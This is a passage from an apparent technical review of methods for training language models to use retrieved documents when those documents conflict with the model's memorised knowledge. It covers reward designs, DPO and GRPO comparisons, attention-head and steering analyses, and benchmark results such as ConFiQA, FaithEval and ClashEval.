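Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, returned to rewarding correct answers but designed the questions more carefully. Their method, CANOE, has GPT-4o write a passage and a question around each fact taken from Wikidata. The 10,000 training questions use four types of passage: some state the answer plainly, some require a chain of up to four facts, some mix relevant text with text for other questions, and some are counterfactual.

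Ordinary GRPO on these questions taught the model to copy phrases from the passage even when the user wanted a summary or an explanation. GPT-4o's rating of its long responses fell from 64.3 out of 100 before training to 23.5 after. The automatic faithfulness score became meaningless, because a copied phrase is always faithful to its source.

Si and colleagues therefore made the model write a full-sentence answer and then a short one, such as "Super Mario originated from Japan" and "Japan". The reward is

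$$R = r_{\text{short}} + r_{\text{long}} + r_{\text{format}},$$

where each term is 0 or 1. The first checks the short answer against the key, and the last checks the layout. To score the long answer, the program puts it in place of the passage and asks the model the question again. If the model then gives the correct short answer, the long one earns its point. With this reward the quality rating rose to 79.7.

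The check on the long answer works poorly for familiar facts. A model that has memorized where Super Mario comes from will answer "Japan" even if the long answer is uninformative. Counterfactual passages fix this problem because the memorized short answer is then wrong.

The table gives accuracy on three tests in which passages contradict common knowledge. CNQ consists of Natural Questions passages with substituted answers, and the FaithEval questions are multiple choice.

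| Model | ConFiQA | CNQ | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 58.2 | 45.2 | 52.0 |
| with SFT on the same questions | 70.3 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
| with Context-DPO | 72.9 | 62.3 | 37.5 |
| with CANOE | 80.9 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 61.0 | 68.2 | 56.1 |
| with SFT on the same questions | 69.8 | 65.3 | 50.3 |
| with Context-DPO | 70.6 | 70.1 | 45.7 |
| with CANOE | 75.2 | 76.4 | 70.5 |

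The FaithEval column is the most informative because ConFiQA, which also starts from Wikidata facts, resembles the training data of both CANOE and Context-DPO. On FaithEval, SFT and Context-DPO made both models worse, while CANOE made them much better. Si and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The models also kept their accuracy on a version of FaithEval without passages, where the factually true answer counts as correct.

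Counterfactual passages explain only part of the gain. When Si and colleagues replaced them with factual ones, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on short-answer tasks fell from 73.1% to 67.8%, still far above the original 51.9%. That average includes tests without conflicts, so it doesn't measure how much the counterfactual passages reduced override.

### Which methods faced a conflict

Only two of the six methods have results on documents that contradict what the model remembers.

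| Method | What earns the reward | Test on conflicting documents | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy-Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | The substituted answer | Yes, with substituted and coherent passages | General benchmarks |
| CANOE (Si and colleagues) | Correct short and long answers | Yes, on ConFiQA, CNQ and FaithEval | Summaries, long answers |
| CTRL-RAG (Tan and colleagues) | Text that depends on a document | No | Placeholder facts, accuracy with and without documents |
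| LongRLVR (Chen and colleagues) | Naming relevant chunks | No | Questions on long texts |
| VERITAS (Zhou and colleagues) | Thoughts that use search results | No | A model judge's ratings |
| FaithRL (Gui and colleagues) | Steps that use the required facts | No | A model judge's ratings, missing documents |

The two methods with such results are also the two that trained on counterfactual passages. The other four may also reduce override, since a model that names and discusses the right passage is more likely to have processed its contents. But each of them mostly rewards behaviour that looks the same whether the model took a fact from the document or from memory, and training on documents that agree with memory would not correct this. Testing the trained models on ConFiQA or FaithEval would show whether they reduce override, and would take little effort.

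## One model trained three ways, and what changes inside it

The methods described so far started from different models and used different data, so their results cannot show whether SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning is best at making a model follow its documents. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, an audit that Prakhar Gupta and Vaibhav Gupta published in September 2026, compares all three from one starting model. It also examines whether training gives the model a new way to follow documents or strengthens one it already had, building on earlier research into what inside a model determines whether it answers from the document or from memory.

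### Attention heads and the choice of source

A transformer processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads. Each head has its own attention weights over the earlier tokens and copies information from the tokens it weights most. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 1,200 heads.

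Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave GPT-2 XL and other older models prompts that said the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital. Some attention heads in the middle and late layers ("memory heads") mainly supported the memorised answer, Paris, while others ("context heads") mainly supported the prompt's answer, Rome.

To measure a head's influence, Jin and colleagues ran the model again with "Rome" replaced by a token for an unknown word. They inserted that head's output from the second run into the first and checked how far the balance between the two answers moved. They then switched off the heads that worked most against the source they wanted the model to use. Across eight models, this raised the share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7% when they wanted the model to use its memory, and the share of document answers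 from 50.3% to 88.8% when they wanted it to use the document. Switching off heads chosen on questions about capitals also worked on questions about official languages. They did not test what other abilities a model loses when those heads are off.

The name "memory head" may be misleading. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continued with the false answer 96% of the time. The two heads that did most to favour "Apple" both attended to the word "Google" and lowered its score rather than raising the score of "Apple". Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five increased the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. A model that answers from memory may therefore have read the document's answer and suppressed it.

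Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on the original models but found them much weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, where changing the most influential heads raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. Over half the prompts were about vehicles or computers, where the product's name often gives the answer away, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". On most other topics, GPT-2 small still usually gave the false answer after its heads were changed. Replacing the repeated sentence with a question raised its true answers from 5% to about 50% without any change to its heads, which shows that much of the copying had come from the repetition.

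A head's role also depends on the document. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, identified the four heads in Google's Gemma-2B whose removal most increased the probability of a false answer stated in one sentence. When a coherent passage supported the false answer, removing two of those heads made that answer less probable. Removals could also counteract each other. With a coherent passage, removing the single most effective head raised the memorised answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14, probably because changing an early head alters the input to later ones.

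Their method, JuICE, runs the model twice to avoid this. It selects heads that help with every kind of conflict, records their outputs in an ordinary run, and adds scaled copies of them in a second. JuICE could largely reverse a model's preference for a false but coherent passage.

### A single direction for the choice

Researchers can treat a token's activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space may correspond to a property, such as whether the model is about to use the document. They can test this by steering, which means moving the activations along that direction while the model runs, and then checking whether its answer changes.

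Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to use or ignore a passage as instructed. They then ran the same question and passage with each instruction and searched for a direction $u$, of length 1, along which exchanging the activations between the two runs also exchanged the answers. They found one at layer 16. To steer the model, they removed the instruction and replaced the activations $h$ at the last token of the prompt with

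$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u,$$

which sets the position along $u$ to a fixed value $c$ and leaves everything else unchanged. They used $c = 6$ for the passage and $c = -6$ for memory.

A question counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer for both settings. Steering achieved this on 83% of questions, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the instruct model before its special training, much better than written instructions did in that model. It also worked in the base model when the prompt included worked examples. This suggests that the ability to switch sources existed before the special training.

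Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 and Mistral models. Steering was less effective when the model had to reason from the passage. For example, steering worked better when the passage stated that (5+1)/2 = 7 than when it stated only that 5+1 = 8. Context-DPO had a similar weakness on multi-step questions.

Activations may also show whether a document conflicts with a model's memory, which an answer key cannot show. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) found that statements agreeing with a model's memory and statements contradicting it produced separate clusters of activations, which tended to be more distinct in later layers. The paper's method, ProbeRAG, trains a small classifier to detect conflicting sentences, marks them in the prompt, and rewards the model during SFT for attending to them. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on ConFiQA's single-hop questions from 49.0%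 to 91.7%.

### Nine recipes from one starting model

Gupta and Gupta trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways. Five recipes used GRPO, three used SFT, and one used DPO on preference pairs from ConFiQA. Four of the GRPO recipes used HotpotQA, whose documents are unedited, and rewarded word overlap with the correct answer. Some of these four added another component to the reward. The fifth GRPO recipe used counterfactual documents and rewarded the document's answer.

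They tested the models on CounterFact, a set of simple facts, in nearly the same format that Ortu and colleagues used. The prompt gives a false statement and then repeats its beginning for the model to complete. Before any training, they selected 1,089 facts that the starting model could state without a document, and used the same facts for every recipe. The starting model's update rate was 55.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

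| Recipe | One run | Mean of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correct answers | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| GRPO, correct answers, prompt stressing evidence | +3.6 | +1.7 |
| GRPO, correct answers and citations | +0.4 | – |
| GRPO, correct answers and use of context | +1.8 | – |
| GRPO, the counterfactual document's answer | +0.8 | – |
| SFT without conflicts | +2.5 | about +1.9 |
| SFT on a KAFT-style mixture | +4.4 | +4.7 |
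| SFT on 78% conflict data | +6.2 | +6.3 |
| DPO on ConFiQA pairs | +8.7 | +9.2 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the gains from the two repeated GRPO recipes include zero. A further test supports the conclusion that both gained less than the 4.4 points conflict SFT gained over SFT without conflicts. The other three GRPO results come from single runs, so differences of a point or so between them mean little.

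With the answer-only recipe, GRPO raised the overlap score it rewarded from 44.2 to 56.3 out of 100 on HotpotQA. A model this small probably can't answer many HotpotQA questions from memory, so it probably got better at finding answers in documents. But that barely changed whether it used the document or its memory when the two disagreed.

Two of the GRPO recipes resemble methods that their developers had not tested on conflicting documents. The citation reward is similar to LongRLVR's reward for naming the right passages. The reward for using context compares the answer's probability with and without the documents, much as CTRL-RAG does. The two recipes' small gains are a reason to doubt that such rewards reduce override when the training documents agree with memory. This evidence is weak because the audit combined each reward with a more heavily weighted answer reward and trained only one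 small model, once per recipe.

### Large gains on familiar documents

DPO improved scores much more on ConFiQA, the benchmark that also supplied its training pairs. The rise of 36 to 60 points mentioned earlier is in the update rate, across five Qwen, Llama and Phi models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The next table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on three tests. The last column divides the gain by the largest possible gain.

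| Test | Before DPO, % | After DPO, % | Share of possible gain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, single-hop | 58.6 | 96.4 | 91 |
| CounterFact | 55.8 | 64.6 | 20 |
| FaithEval | 68.4 | 71.6 | 10 |

DPO almost eliminated override on one kind of document but only slightly reduced it on the others. The model seems to have learned something more specific to ConFiQA's passages or question format, along with a weaker general preference for the document. A general rule to follow the document should have brought the three shares closer together.

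The scoring may exaggerate the difference. The audit searches the text of each response for the two answers, so it can miscount a response that gives one answer and later mentions the other. Gupta and Gupta also had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judge a sample of responses. By its judgements, DPO raised the share of responses following the document by 16 points on CounterFact (from 45% to 61%) and 24 points on ConFiQA (from 46% to 70%). On this measure, more of the improvement carried over to CounterFact than the update rates suggest. One of the two researchers labelled 100 responses without seeing either score and agreed with the judge more often than with the text matching.

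On CounterFact, DPO still gained about three points more than conflict SFT, but neither method was clearly better on FaithEval. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71.6% on FaithEval with DPO and 70.5% with conflict SFT, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 77.9% with DPO and 78.4% with conflict SFT. Gupta and Gupta don't claim that either method is better on this benchmark, because the order changed with the details of the scoring. DPO lowered Llama-3.2-3B's HotpotQA score by 9.5 points but left the smallest Qwen model's score unchanged. A developer who chose DPO for its ConFiQA result could get a model that is little better than an SFT model on other conflicting documents and worse at ordinary questions.

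### What the trained models kept

Gupta and Gupta switched off each of the starting model's 336 heads in turn and listed the eight that most affected the choice between document and memory. They repeated this for six of the trained versions. Each shared seven or eight of its top eight heads with the starting model, whereas two random sets of eight would share 0.2 on average.

Switching these heads off reversed the model's preferred answer in 84.3% of conflict cases, but in only 0.8% of cases on a similar task that required recall alone. The top eight heads for recall were entirely different. Training therefore did not replace the heads that handle conflicts. But the GRPO versions, whose behaviour hardly changed, shared all eight conflict heads, so the overlap cannot explain why DPO gained more.

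For stronger evidence, they steered the models along a direction estimated before any training. This direction was the difference between the starting model's average activations on questions where it followed the document and on questions where it gave the memorised answer. The table shows the percentage of ConFiQA responses that gave only the document's answer, with a random direction of the same length as a control.

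| Model | Steering | Estimated direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 1.5B | Added | 56.9 | 46.0 |
| Starting model, 7B | Added | 43.4 | 33.7 |
| Conflict SFT, 1.5B | Subtracted | 26.7 | 67.2 |
| DPO, 1.5B | Subtracted | 42.5 | 70.1 |
| DPO, 3B | Subtracted | 49.3 | 65.5 |
| DPO, 7B | Subtracted | 52.6 | 70.1 |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B | Subtracted | 59.5 | 79.2 |

Subtracting the direction made every trained model follow the document less. Gupta and Gupta conclude that the gains largely depend on mechanisms already in the starting model. The table shows that the trained models still use this direction, but it is less clear whether training produced its gains through it. The subtraction was about half the typical length of the activations, and it pushed the conflict-SFT model to 26.7%, far below the starting model's 46.7% without steering, so it did more than undo the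 training. A more precise test would measure how far training had moved the activations along the direction and reverse only that movement.

Adding the direction to the starting model avoids this problem, because it tests whether the direction can produce the gain without training. On 137 ConFiQA questions whose answers the starting model knew, it followed the document in 46.7% of cases without steering and 56.9% with it, while the DPO model did so in 75.9%. Steering therefore recovered

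$$\frac{56.9 - 46.7}{75.9 - 46.7} = 35\%$$

of DPO's gain. It changed 14 answers in favour of the document and none against, with little effect on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. A stronger push recovered 40% but changed the model's predictions more than the researchers' limit allowed. The prompt that presents the passage as Bob's opinion did almost as well as steering, at 55.5%.

At least two things could explain the other 65%. Steering applied the same push to every question at a single layer, while DPO could adjust every layer and respond differently to each question. DPO may also have taught the model something this direction does not capture. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that they cannot rule out new computation elsewhere in the network.

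The direction hardly changed during DPO training. The model made about 90% of its eventual gain on ConFiQA in the first fifth of training, and the direction estimated at that point was almost parallel to the original (a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means identical). This fits the idea that DPO strengthened a preference already present in Alibaba's instruction-tuned model, which had itself gone through several kinds of training. Minder and colleagues successfully steered a base Llama model, which suggests that such directions can arise in pretraining, but the audit did not test that for Qwen.

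### How steering distorts the update rate

Gupta and Gupta warn that ratios such as the update rate can hide the effect of steering, because they leave out responses that match neither the document's answer nor the memorised one. Suppose a model gives the document's answer to 50 of 100 questions and the memorised answer to the other 50. After steering, it gives each answer 30 times and something else 40 times. The update rate is 50% before and after, although the model now follows the document on 20 fewer questions.

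In one of their own experiments, steering appeared to reduce reliance on the document by 4.0 points when measured by the update rate, but the reduction was 16.2 points when they counted document answers as a share of all the known questions. Steering can also change which facts the model can state without a document, and so which questions enter the test. They recommend choosing the questions before steering, keeping that set fixed, and reporting separately how many responses match neither answer.

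The audit still uses the update rate to compare trained models, so the same problem could affect those comparisons. DPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's update rate on ConFiQA by 38 points, but on the 137 questions above it raised the share of all responses that followed the document by only 29 points.

### Why GRPO gained so little

The most surprising failure is the GRPO recipe that trained on counterfactual documents. It rewarded the document's answer and gave no reward for the memorised one, but the model gained only 0.8 points. Trustworthy-Alignment used a similar reward and nearly stopped the model's memory from overriding the document, and CANOE also produced large gains.

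*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* provides a check on CANOE, which it compared with its own method. On ConFiQA's single-hop questions, CANOE raised the share of exactly correct answers from 49.0% to 77.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 64.2% to 86.5% for Qwen3-8B. Context-DPO did about as well on Llama, at 76.7%, but left Qwen3-8B at 63.9%. Qwen3-8B's scores on the other four test sets also stayed within 0.3 points of the originals, so that DPO run probably barely changed the model. Both reinforcement learning and DPO have worked in some experiments and failed in others, so the audit's ranking may not hold for other versions of the same methods.

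Gupta and Gupta considered whether the GRPO models had too few chances to learn, since GRPO needs the rollouts in a group to earn different rewards. The document's answer appeared in at least one of eight rollouts for only 38.0% of the training questions, and in 61.3% of groups every rollout earned the same reward.

They tried to fix this with a warm start, training the model by SFT on 200 examples before GRPO. The document's answer then appeared in 45.3% of groups, and the update rate on CounterFact rose by 2.3 points. Running GRPO afterwards added only 0.1 points.

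This result counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that a few more successful rollouts would be enough. It does not rule out a shortage of useful groups, because about 62% of groups still had equal rewards after the warm start. In the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the number of groups with a success determined whether a model learned the rarer action, and the warm start increased that number by only about a fifth. Gupta and Gupta also call the GRPO recipe "identical" without saying which of the five they repeated. If it was one of the four that used HotpotQA, more correct answers might not have taught the model to prefer the document when it conflicts with the model's memory.

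Training length could also matter. The GRPO runs lasted 200 steps, while DPO made three passes through 4,500 pairs. Llama-2-7B was slow to start improving under Trustworthy-Alignment, so a run that stopped early would have looked like a failure. The choice of test may also have understated GRPO's progress. Its 0.8-point gain was measured on CounterFact, where even DPO gained only 9 points, and the model might have improved more on documents like those it trained on.

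Gupta and Gupta say they compared complete recipes, which differ in data, amount of training and objective. To measure how much the objective matters, researchers could train copies of one model with SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same ConFiQA passages, continue each run until its own training score stopped improving, and test all three on documents from another source.

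## When the document is wrong: training models to choose between sources

Context-DPO trains a model to give the answer in a ConFiQA passage even though that answer is false. Knowledgeable-R1, described below, trains on the same benchmark but counts that answer as a mistake.

### The case for each side

One view is that a model given documents should answer from them alone. The operator chose the documents, often because they contain something the model doesn't know or has learned wrongly, such as a hospital's own dosing protocol. Answers from documents are also easier to check. A reader can look up the passage and the operator can correct it if it's wrong, but neither can inspect a fact the model recalled. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models*, add that there would be no need to retrieve text if it were not generally more helpful than memory.

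The other view is that retrieved documents can be wrong, so a model should resist a document it has good reason to doubt. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this situated faithfulness, meaning that the model gives the correct answer whether or not the document is correct. Web pages can be outdated, careless or deliberately misleading, and an operator who searches the web has not read the pages in advance. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) mentions Google's AI search summaries, which advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the system retrieved satirical or mistaken pages. A large model probably learned enough in pretraining to reject that advice.

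Answering only from the documents suits contracts, company policies and patient records, where the document often determines the right answer. It also suits fiction and hypothetical questions, where the answer need not be true. Resisting a document that contradicts the model's memory suits open web searches about settled facts, especially when the user will act on the answer without checking it. Neither policy is safe for web searches about facts that change, because the page may be wrong and the model's memory may be out of date.

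The disagreement is partly about what counts as a good reason to doubt the document. In the bus fare example, a model's confidence in the £2 it remembers is not enough, because it may have learned that fare thoroughly before the fare changed. A model could give the document's answer and mention that it remembers a different one. That would often be the most useful response, but none of the training methods below specifically rewards it.

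### How the share of wrong documents changes the answer

The better policy depends on how often the documents are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always finds the document's answer and is confident in its memory on half the questions, and that its memory is right on 90% of those. Let $w$ be the share of documents that are wrong, and assume it is the same whether or not the model is confident.

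A model that always follows the document has an accuracy of $1-w$. If it follows the document unless it is confident, its accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5\,(1-w) = 0.95 - 0.5w.$$

| Wrong documents, % | Always follow, % correct | Follow unless confident, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 |
| 2 | 98 | 94 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 | 70 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 | 70 |

The policies are equally accurate when 10% of the documents are wrong, which is also the error rate of the model's confident memories. If the model were confident on more questions, the gap between the policies would grow at other document error rates, but they would still be equally accurate at 10%. For facts that change often, confident memories might be right only 60% of the time, and resisting the document would then improve accuracy only if more than 40% of the documents were wrong.

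When documents are rarely wrong, a conflict between the document and the model's memory usually means the memory is wrong. Suppose 2% of documents and 10% of the model's confident answers from memory are wrong, and the errors are independent. The document will then be right and the memory wrong on 9.8% of the questions the model is confident about, and the reverse will be true on only 1.8%.

Researchers who study resistance often use many more wrong documents than this. Huang and colleagues tested each question once with a correct document and once with an incorrect one, then averaged the two accuracies. That equal mix corresponds to the last row of the table, where resistance looks best. A model could improve greatly on such a test and still become less accurate in a system whose documents are nearly always right.

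### What ClashEval found in 2024

Wu and colleagues measured how often models followed documents that contained wrong answers. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from web pages on drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They then changed the answer in each page by different amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. Changes to names ranged from slight ("Bob Green" to "Rob Greene") to absurd ("Bob Green" to "Blob Lawnface").

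In the table, the first two columns of percentages cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column covers the reverse.

| Model | Adopted the document's wrong answer, % | Kept its own right answer, % | Kept its own wrong answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 7.4 |
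| Llama-3-8B | 52.9 | 20.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 5.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, models override their correct knowledge over 60% of the time, but only the two OpenAI models did so that often. The last column fits Kortukov and colleagues' finding that models seldom repeat a wrong answer from memory when a real document corrects it. On this test, models accepted false documents far more often than they rejected true ones.

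The further a document's answer was from the truth, the less likely the models were to adopt it. They were therefore worst at catching small errors, such as a slightly wrong dose, which a human reader would also be likely to miss. The models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer a model gave without the document. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even a model that was nearly certain of its own answer often followed the document.

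Wu and colleagues then tried a correction that needs no training. It compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document and uses the one with higher confidence. Models tend to be highly confident whenever they have a document, so the better version compares percentiles instead of raw probabilities. This version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. GPT-4o adopted wrong answers from documents about two-thirds less often, but it kept its own wrong answers four times as often.

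That is a good trade in a test where documents that correct the model and documents that mislead it seem to have been about equally common. Judging by the published rates, it would be a bad trade if the correcting documents outnumbered the misleading ones by more than about three to one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their data contains more errors than ordinary retrieval, so their rates do not estimate how often models are misled in practice.

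These models are now old, but Lai and Huang found the same weakness in GPT-5.1.

### Training a model to argue for the better source

Huang and colleagues wanted models to explicitly weigh their memory against the supplied document. They tested models on documents that GPT-4o had altered and on real Reddit posts containing factual mistakes. A model can resist a wrong document only if it knows the answer, so its accuracy with wrong documents cannot exceed its accuracy without documents. If accuracy without documents is 60%, the highest possible average over correct and incorrect documents is $(100 + 60)/2 = 80\%$.

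In one approach, the model answers from memory and from the document separately, then reasons about which answer to trust. In another, a fixed rule determines which answer to use, for example the remembered one whenever the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. Reasoning worked better for GPT-4o, improving on ordinary prompting by up to 24.2 points, while rules worked better for Llama-3-8B, which was worse at judging its own answers.

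To improve the smaller model's reasoning, Huang and colleagues trained it with a form of DPO called CR-DPO. When the model's own answer was wrong and the document was right, they told the model so and asked it to explain why. They used this explanation as the chosen response. They then told the model the opposite and used its new explanation as the rejected response. When the model's own answer was right, they reversed the roles. This training raised Llama-3-8B's score by 8.9 points on average, including on datasets it had not trained on.

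The construction also reveals a weakness, because the model can write an argument for whichever source it is told to favour. Only the answer key determines which argument training reinforces. If the model checks a true document against related facts that are themselves out of date, it may argue persuasively for rejecting the document.

### Preference pairs for two kinds of error

DPO can also train a model to choose between sources without written reasoning. In *KnowPO*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) made preference pairs for two errors. One is ignoring a document that answers the question, which they call contextual ignorance. The other is taking an answer from text that does not support one, which they call contextual overinclusion.

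In their example, the model is asked to name the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election, and its answer from memory is Joe Biden. The table shows the three kinds of pair.

| Supplied documents | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reports that Kamala Harris replaced Biden | Harris | Biden | Ignorance |
| The same documents, which also mention Mark Kelly | Harris | Kelly | Overinclusion |
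| Only an account of the 1968 election | Biden | Hubert Humphrey | Overinclusion |

Each prompt has four passages, of which at most one answers the question. Training starts with SFT on the chosen responses, then uses the ordinary DPO loss. The researchers kept the chosen and rejected responses similar in length and used equal numbers of pairs for and against using the context. When they did not control length, Baichuan2-7B, an open Chinese model, followed conflicting documents in 54.5% of cases, compared with 80.6% when they did. The model had learned to prefer longer responses, which in this data were usually the ones that answered from memory.

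On SQuAD 2.0 questions, the full method raised how often Llama-2-13B followed conflicting documents from 52.7% to 76.1%. When the documents were irrelevant, the model gave its remembered answer 44.6% of the time, up from 12.0%. SFT alone reached 76.0% and 42.9%, so DPO added little for this model. DPO helped Baichuan2 more, raising the share of conflicting documents that model followed from 71.1% to 80.6%.

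The method's main limitation is that it never teaches a model to reject a relevant but false document. Some of its training passages contain invented answers, and the model must still follow them. Ignoring whether a passage is true probably makes the task easier to learn, because the model can tell from the prompt whether a passage answers the question but may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct.

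#### Retrieval Preference Optimisation

*RPO* (Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) trains models to reject false or misleading documents. It asks the model each question with and without retrieved documents, and keeps the question only if exactly one answer is right. The right answer becomes the chosen response, so some training pairs favour the document and others favour memory.

Retrieval Preference Optimisation adds a term to the margin $m$ in the DPO loss:

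$$-\log\sigma\left(m \pm \frac{\beta}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi(D\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the question without the documents, $D$ is the retrieved text and $|D|$ is its length. The sign is plus when the answer from the documents is right and minus when the remembered answer is right. The new term trains the model to assign higher probability to helpful documents given the question, and lower probability to misleading ones. Yan and colleagues intend this to teach the model to judge the documents itself, so that it needs no separate checking step when it answers.

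The new term contains neither answer, however, so it can make the right one more likely only indirectly, through the weights that both tasks share. Training could reduce the loss by changing how well the model predicts the documents, without changing which source it uses.

Yan and colleagues also argue that ordinary DPO struggles here because a remembered answer is often very improbable once the document is in the prompt. As a hypothetical example, if the document's answer starts out 19 times as probable as the remembered one, training that triples the odds of the remembered answer still leaves the document's answer over six times as probable. The new loss keeps DPO's comparison with a reference model, so it may not remove this problem.

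The method improved accuracy. Llama-2-7B trained with it answered 45.3% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 43.5% under DPO, 36.0% under SFT and 22.0% before training. On TriviaQA it scored 57.6%, while DPO scored 51.7%, slightly below the untrained model. But the method was still far from reliable when retrieval failed. When every retrieved document for PopQA was wrong, accuracy rose only from 18.6% to 23.5%. Part of the shortfall is probably because the model didn't know some of the answers, since some of PopQA's subjects are obscure.

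### Paired rollouts with and without the document

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, a reinforcement learning method. It targets cases where the model follows a false document in every rollout, so GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce.

Knowledgeable-R1 therefore samples some answers with the document in the prompt and others without it. It then treats each answer sampled without the document as a response to the prompt with the document, and calculates the model's probability of giving that answer to that prompt. The method rewards answers that match the true answer. It uses the version of GRPO's advantage that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

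When a remembered answer is placed after the document, its advantage is calculated relative to all the answers from both sources. An answer written with the document gets the sum of two advantages, one relative to this shared group and one relative only to other answers written with the document. The second comparison is meant to favour the document when both sources are right. The objective also trains the model to answer correctly without a document.

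Suppose a false document misleads all four rollouts that include it, while three of the four answers from memory, without the document, are right. Ordinary GRPO on the four rollouts with the document would have no effect because they all receive the same reward. When all eight rollouts share a group, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct answer from memory has an advantage of about +1.3. The update makes that answer more probable even when the prompt includes the false document.

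Most documents are helpful, so remembered answers often lose this comparison, and training could suppress them altogether. To prevent this, the method multiplies their negative advantages by a factor $\beta$ between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training. On ConFiQA, $\beta$ settled at 0.01 within eight steps, after which a wrong remembered answer received only 1% of the normal penalty.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on ConFiQA questions, where the correct answer is always the true one.

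| Training | Correct documents, single-hop | Correct documents, multi-hop | Wrong documents, single-hop | Wrong documents, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 65.7 | 11.3 | 13.5 |
| SFT | 74.7 | 72.0 | 22.0 | 24.9 |
| GRPO with documents | 80.0 | 77.6 | 26.0 | 26.9 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 80.9 | 75.1 | 29.4 | 43.9 |

The gains are larger on questions that the original model could answer without a document. When multi-hop questions in this subset came with wrong documents, accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 57.6% for GRPO. The trained model also improved on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which mix useful passages with distracting ones, although it had not trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

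The paper's abstract says that accuracy does not suffer when the documents are correct. This is true compared with the untrained model, but on multi-hop questions with correct documents, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 2.5 points below GRPO, and 4.3 points below it with Llama-3.1-8B. The factor $\beta$ seems to be part of the reason. On one set of ConFiQA questions, keeping $\beta$ fixed reduced accuracy from 79.6% to 52.2% when memory was right and the document wrong, but raised it from 69.1% to 72.7% when the document was right and memory wrong. The paper reports that giving more weight to answers written with the document closes the gap with GRPO on correct documents while keeping most of its resistance to wrong ones.

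A more serious weakness is that the tests do not show how the model recognises a wrong document. Half of its ConFiQA training documents were wrong, so it might partly learn to detect the flaws left by replacing names, which would not help against a well-written falsehood. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* reports that the method still beat GRPO on wrong documents when only 1% of its training documents were wrong, so it does not depend on an even mixture. Tests with ClashEval's small numerical errors, or with true documents that contradict a confident but outdated memory, would be more informative.

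### Letting the instruction decide

Another option is to train the model to use whichever source the operator or user asks for. Two preference pairs can then share a document and prefer opposite answers without contradicting each other, because their prompts contain different instructions. A developer could train on ConFiQA passages, rewarding the false answer when the instruction is to use only the document and the true answer when it is to rely on memory. Minder and colleagues successfully trained a Llama model to use or ignore a passage on request.

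Models without such training are less dependable. In *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with three instructions. Under "context-exclusive", the model must use only the documents and say it doesn't know if they don't contain the answer. Under "context-first", it may fall back on memory if the documents don't help. Under "memory-first", it should use the documents only when it is unsure. They tested each instruction with documents that agreed with the model's memory, documents that contradicted it and documents that were irrelevant, making nine combinations.

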